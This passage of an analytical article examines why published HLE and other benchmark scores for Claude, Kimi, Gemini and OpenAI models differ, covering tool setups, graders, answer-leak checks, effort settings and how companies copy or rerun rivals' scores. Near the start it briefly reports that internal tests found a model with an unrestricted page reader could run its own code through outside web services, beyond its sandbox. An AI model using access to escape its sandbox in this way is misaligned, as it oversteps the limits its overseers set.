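| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 63.9% | 63.8% | 7.4 to 6.0 points |

The gain from tools fell by 1.4 points for both models, so the two drops may have a common cause in the tool setup. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, but its description of the September test differs from July's in two ways.

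One is a restricted page reader, which in September let the model open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results or links on pages it had read. Anthropic introduced the restriction after internal tests showed that a model with an unrestricted reader could run its own code through outside web services, beyond the sandbox. The July card mentions no such limit. On the carpathite question, a model with the restricted reader would have to find a link to coronene's entry in a chemical database, because it couldn't type in the address.

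The other change is the model that checks transcripts for leaked answers. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 for this in July and Claude Opus 5 in September. A better model could catch more cases, as happened on a small scale in February, when an improved detector flagged three more and Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Three questions out of 2,500 are worth 0.12 points. The new model would have needed to catch about 28 more cases to explain Opus 5's whole drop, so the page reader seems the likelier cause. Nothing published separates the two effects.

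Chance is a weaker explanation. A single run at 64% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of 0.96 points, and the part that comes from the model's own randomness can't be larger than that. If both scores are averages of five trials, the standard error of their difference is at most

0.96 × √(2/5) = 0.61 points.

The 1.1-point drop is therefore at least 1.8 standard errors. Fable 5 complicates the comparison because its closed-book score rose by 1.3 points while its score with tools barely changed. The September column is headed "Claude Fable 5/Mythos 5", so Anthropic may have tested the version without the stricter safeguards this time.

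Readers will have trouble checking the 63.6%, because the September card refers them to the July card for details about earlier Claude models, and the July card lists the old score.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro at 70% and 52%

A second HLE score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, attributed to Artificial Analysis, is 52%, which is 18 points below Moonshot's. The two scores probably come from different tests, because Artificial Analysis now runs HLE-Diamond without tools, so the gap is not good evidence that Moonshot overstated its model's ability.

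Moonshot's previous model gives an idea of how much the tools contributed. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists Kimi K3 at 43.5% without tools and 56.0% with them, so tools fixed 12.5/56.5, or 22%, of its wrong answers. If they fix the same share for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its closed-book score *c* satisfies

0.70 = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.22,

which gives *c* = 61.5%. Tools would then account for 8.5 of the 18 points.

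The share could be higher. LLM Reference's notes on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a Chinese model from August, list scores of 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, so tools fixed 30% of its wrong answers. At that rate, Kimi K3.1 Pro would score 57% without tools, and tools would account for 13 points. The share could also be lower, since tools fixed only about 10% of Claude Fable 5.1's errors. Kimi K3 is the best basis for the estimate because the same company tested it, probably with similar tools.

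The question set accounts for a little more of the difference, because HLE-Diamond has about twice the share of image questions. If Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 15 points lower on image questions than on text questions, the extra image questions lower its overall score by 2 points.

| Source of the gap | If tools fix 22% of errors | If tools fix 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8.5 points | 13 points |
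| More image questions | 2 points | 2 points |
| Unexplained | 7.5 points | 3 points |

The known settings therefore explain between 10.5 and 15 of the 18 points, leaving 3 to 7.5. Sampling error or a different grader could produce a 3-point difference, but 7.5 points would be harder to explain that way. HLE-Diamond's questions may be harder for this model, although its cleaner answer key should raise scores. Moonshot's setup may also have been unusually favorable to the model.

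A closed-book score from Moonshot would help show whether tools explain the gap. A score of about 55% would nearly match Artificial Analysis's figure. A score above 60% would mean that the two organizations disagree about the model's performance even without tools.

### Is Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 5.5?

Aggregators list Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.7% on HLE with tools, 2.3 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If one evaluator had run both models once under the same settings, this gap would be about 2.5 standard errors and would deserve some attention.

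But the two scores come from different companies, and 2.3 points is only about 58 questions. The two scores Anthropic itself measured for Opus 5 differ by almost half that much. A different search engine, a larger token limit or a less thorough check for leaked answers could produce the whole lead.

Too little of Moonshot's setup is publicly documented to rule these out. The previous model's card, *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face, describes the HLE tools only as "general tools". The name "Pro" is also a reason for doubt, because some companies use it for modes that combine several attempts. Parallel agents added 5.8 points to Grok 4's score, more than twice the lead in question. LLM Reference's entry doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro uses such a mode.

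The scores therefore don't show which of the two models is better on HLE. A customer choosing between them should treat them as tied on that test and compare prices or results on tests closer to the intended work. The evidence for Moonshot's progress is stronger. Its score rose by 14 points from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three months, on the same 2,500 questions at the same effort setting. Better search tools could explain some of that gain, but are unlikely to explain all of it because it is so large.

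LLM Reference's leaderboard shows Kimi K3.1 Pro leading by 6.1 points instead of 2.3 because it omits Opus 5.5 (67.7%) and Fable 5.1 (65.0%). The next score it lists is 63.9%. Missing entries are a common problem with lists of tool-assisted scores. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists partly because the main HLE leaderboards exclude tools. Zoom claims that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong answer when asked for the best HLE score.

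The benchmark configuration may also differ from the one customers use. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, it warned on its Kimi site that the chat mode used fewer tools and fewer steps to keep replies fast, and might not reproduce the benchmark scores.

### Copied scores, reruns and blanks

A company comparing its model with competitors' models can copy the competitors' published scores, run the tests itself or leave cells empty, and each choice can change the ranking.

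Copying a competitor's published scores takes little work, and the competitor can hardly object to them. Anthropic generally takes rival scores from the developers' own documents or from public leaderboards, though it sometimes runs the tests itself. But with copied scores, each model in the table has been tested with its own maker's tools, token limit and grader. Copied scores also go out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, with results as of February 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1%, the figure Anthropic corrected to 53.0% that month. The difference is trivial here, but larger corrections would not reach a copied table either.

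One company can even mix sources for its own models. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* uses Scale's leaderboard for Gemini 3 Pro Preview's HLE score and Google's own run for Deep Think's. Part of any difference between the scores may come from differences in setup.

When a company reruns a competitor's model, it tests both models under the same rules, but it chooses those rules and has a stake in the result. For example, OpenAI's table includes another test, HealthBench Professional, which measures the quality of answers to health questions. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, used GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusted the scores for answer length. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1% in this rerun and 62.1% in Anthropic's card, and Opus 5 scored 56.4% and 59.8%.

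OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%. Fable 5.1 is 1.6 points ahead of it by Anthropic's figure and 2.4 points behind it in OpenAI's rerun. The difference between the two Fable 5.1 scores doesn't show that OpenAI treated the Claude models unfairly, because the grader may differ and OpenAI let Opus 5 answer questions that Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI described this procedure in a footnote, which it didn't do for GPQA.

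Blank cells are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's HLE row has no scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so readers can't tell whether Astra improved on Sol, its predecessor. Anthropic's September table also has no HLE score for Sol, the only competing model it includes. Anthropic prints the best score in each row in bold, so Fable 5.1's HLE score is in bold, but the only scores it beat were those of two other Claude models.

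Companies sometimes explain why they left a cell blank. Google left out Claude Opus 4.6's results on two science and mathematics olympiads because the model returned empty responses. It also left out GPT-5.2's result on a programming test because requests kept timing out. OpenAI excluded the Fable models from three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused most of the questions. These are good reasons, because a low score would have reflected the service or its safeguards more than the model. But a blank cell still removes a competitor from the row, so the remaining models move up in the ranking.

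### The best score at any effort

OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting, and higher effort doesn't always raise the score. All Things How, a technology site, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 55.4% on HLE at the second-highest effort and 54.7% at the highest. OpenAI's rule would therefore give the model 0.7 points more than a rule that always uses maximum effort.

Some of that advantage is luck. Suppose two settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the higher score exceeds the true one on average by

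σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

With five equally good settings, the average excess is about 1.16σ. If the run-to-run error is 1 point, picking the best result adds between half a point and a little over one point without any real improvement. Real settings are seldom equally good, so the effect is usually smaller, but Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by only 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond.

The rule also applies unevenly when a company copies scores. Anthropic's HLE figures are for maximum effort, so in OpenAI's HLE row only Astra's score could be chosen from several settings. This makes the Claude models' lead slightly more convincing, because the rule could have helped only Astra.

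### What a launch post needs to state

For a score to be comparable, a company has to name the six settings in its launch post. In practice, it also has to say how it handled leaked answers, what happened when a model refused or a request failed, and where each competitor's score came from. Companies already disclose each of these items somewhere. Meta, for instance, documented its HLE run for Muse Spark 1.1 in an evaluation report that LLM Reference summarises.

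| What to state | Who has stated it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Question set and version | Meta: all 2,500 questions |
| Tools and token limit | Anthropic: search, page fetching and code, up to 1 million tokens |
| Answers per question and how they are combined | Anthropic: average of five trials |
| Effort and how it was chosen | OpenAI: highest score at any effort |
| Prompt | Meta: official HLE protocol |
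| Grader | Meta: o3-mini; Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Protection against leaked answers | Anthropic: published blocklist and transcript review; Meta: four blocked sites |
| Refusals and failed requests | OpenAI, on HealthBench Professional: Opus 5 answered when Fable 5.1 refused |
| Source of competitors' scores | Google: Scale's leaderboard or its own run |

Most of this fits in a footnote of about 30 words. For Fable 5.1, it could read: "All 2,500 HLE questions; search, page fetching and code, with exam sites blocked; 1-million-token limit; average of five trials at maximum effort; graded by Claude Opus 4.6."

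Anthropic's September card comes closest to this standard for HLE, but its section on the benchmark omits the prompt, the search engine, a margin of error and the number of answers that Anthropic regraded as wrong. The last number would be especially useful. If reviewers had confirmed five leaks, readers could ignore the problem, but a hundred would mean that regrading had lowered the score by up to 4 points. Scale Labs already asks evaluators to document the grader, which is one item on the list.

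Companies rarely explain why they leave out settings. The reasons they do give, such as timeouts and refusals, are mostly for missing scores, so their motives for other omissions have to be inferred. Companies write launch posts for customers, most of whom don't care which model graded an exam. Search tools and prompts may be commercial secrets, and each published detail gives competitors something to dispute. A company may also see little point in documenting a test it expects to drop soon.

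A blocklist shows where to find the exam's answers, but Anthropic prints its list in an appendix, so the risk can't be very serious. Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold the details of a search engine, but it doesn't justify leaving out the question set, the number of answers or the grader, which reveal nothing about how the model works.
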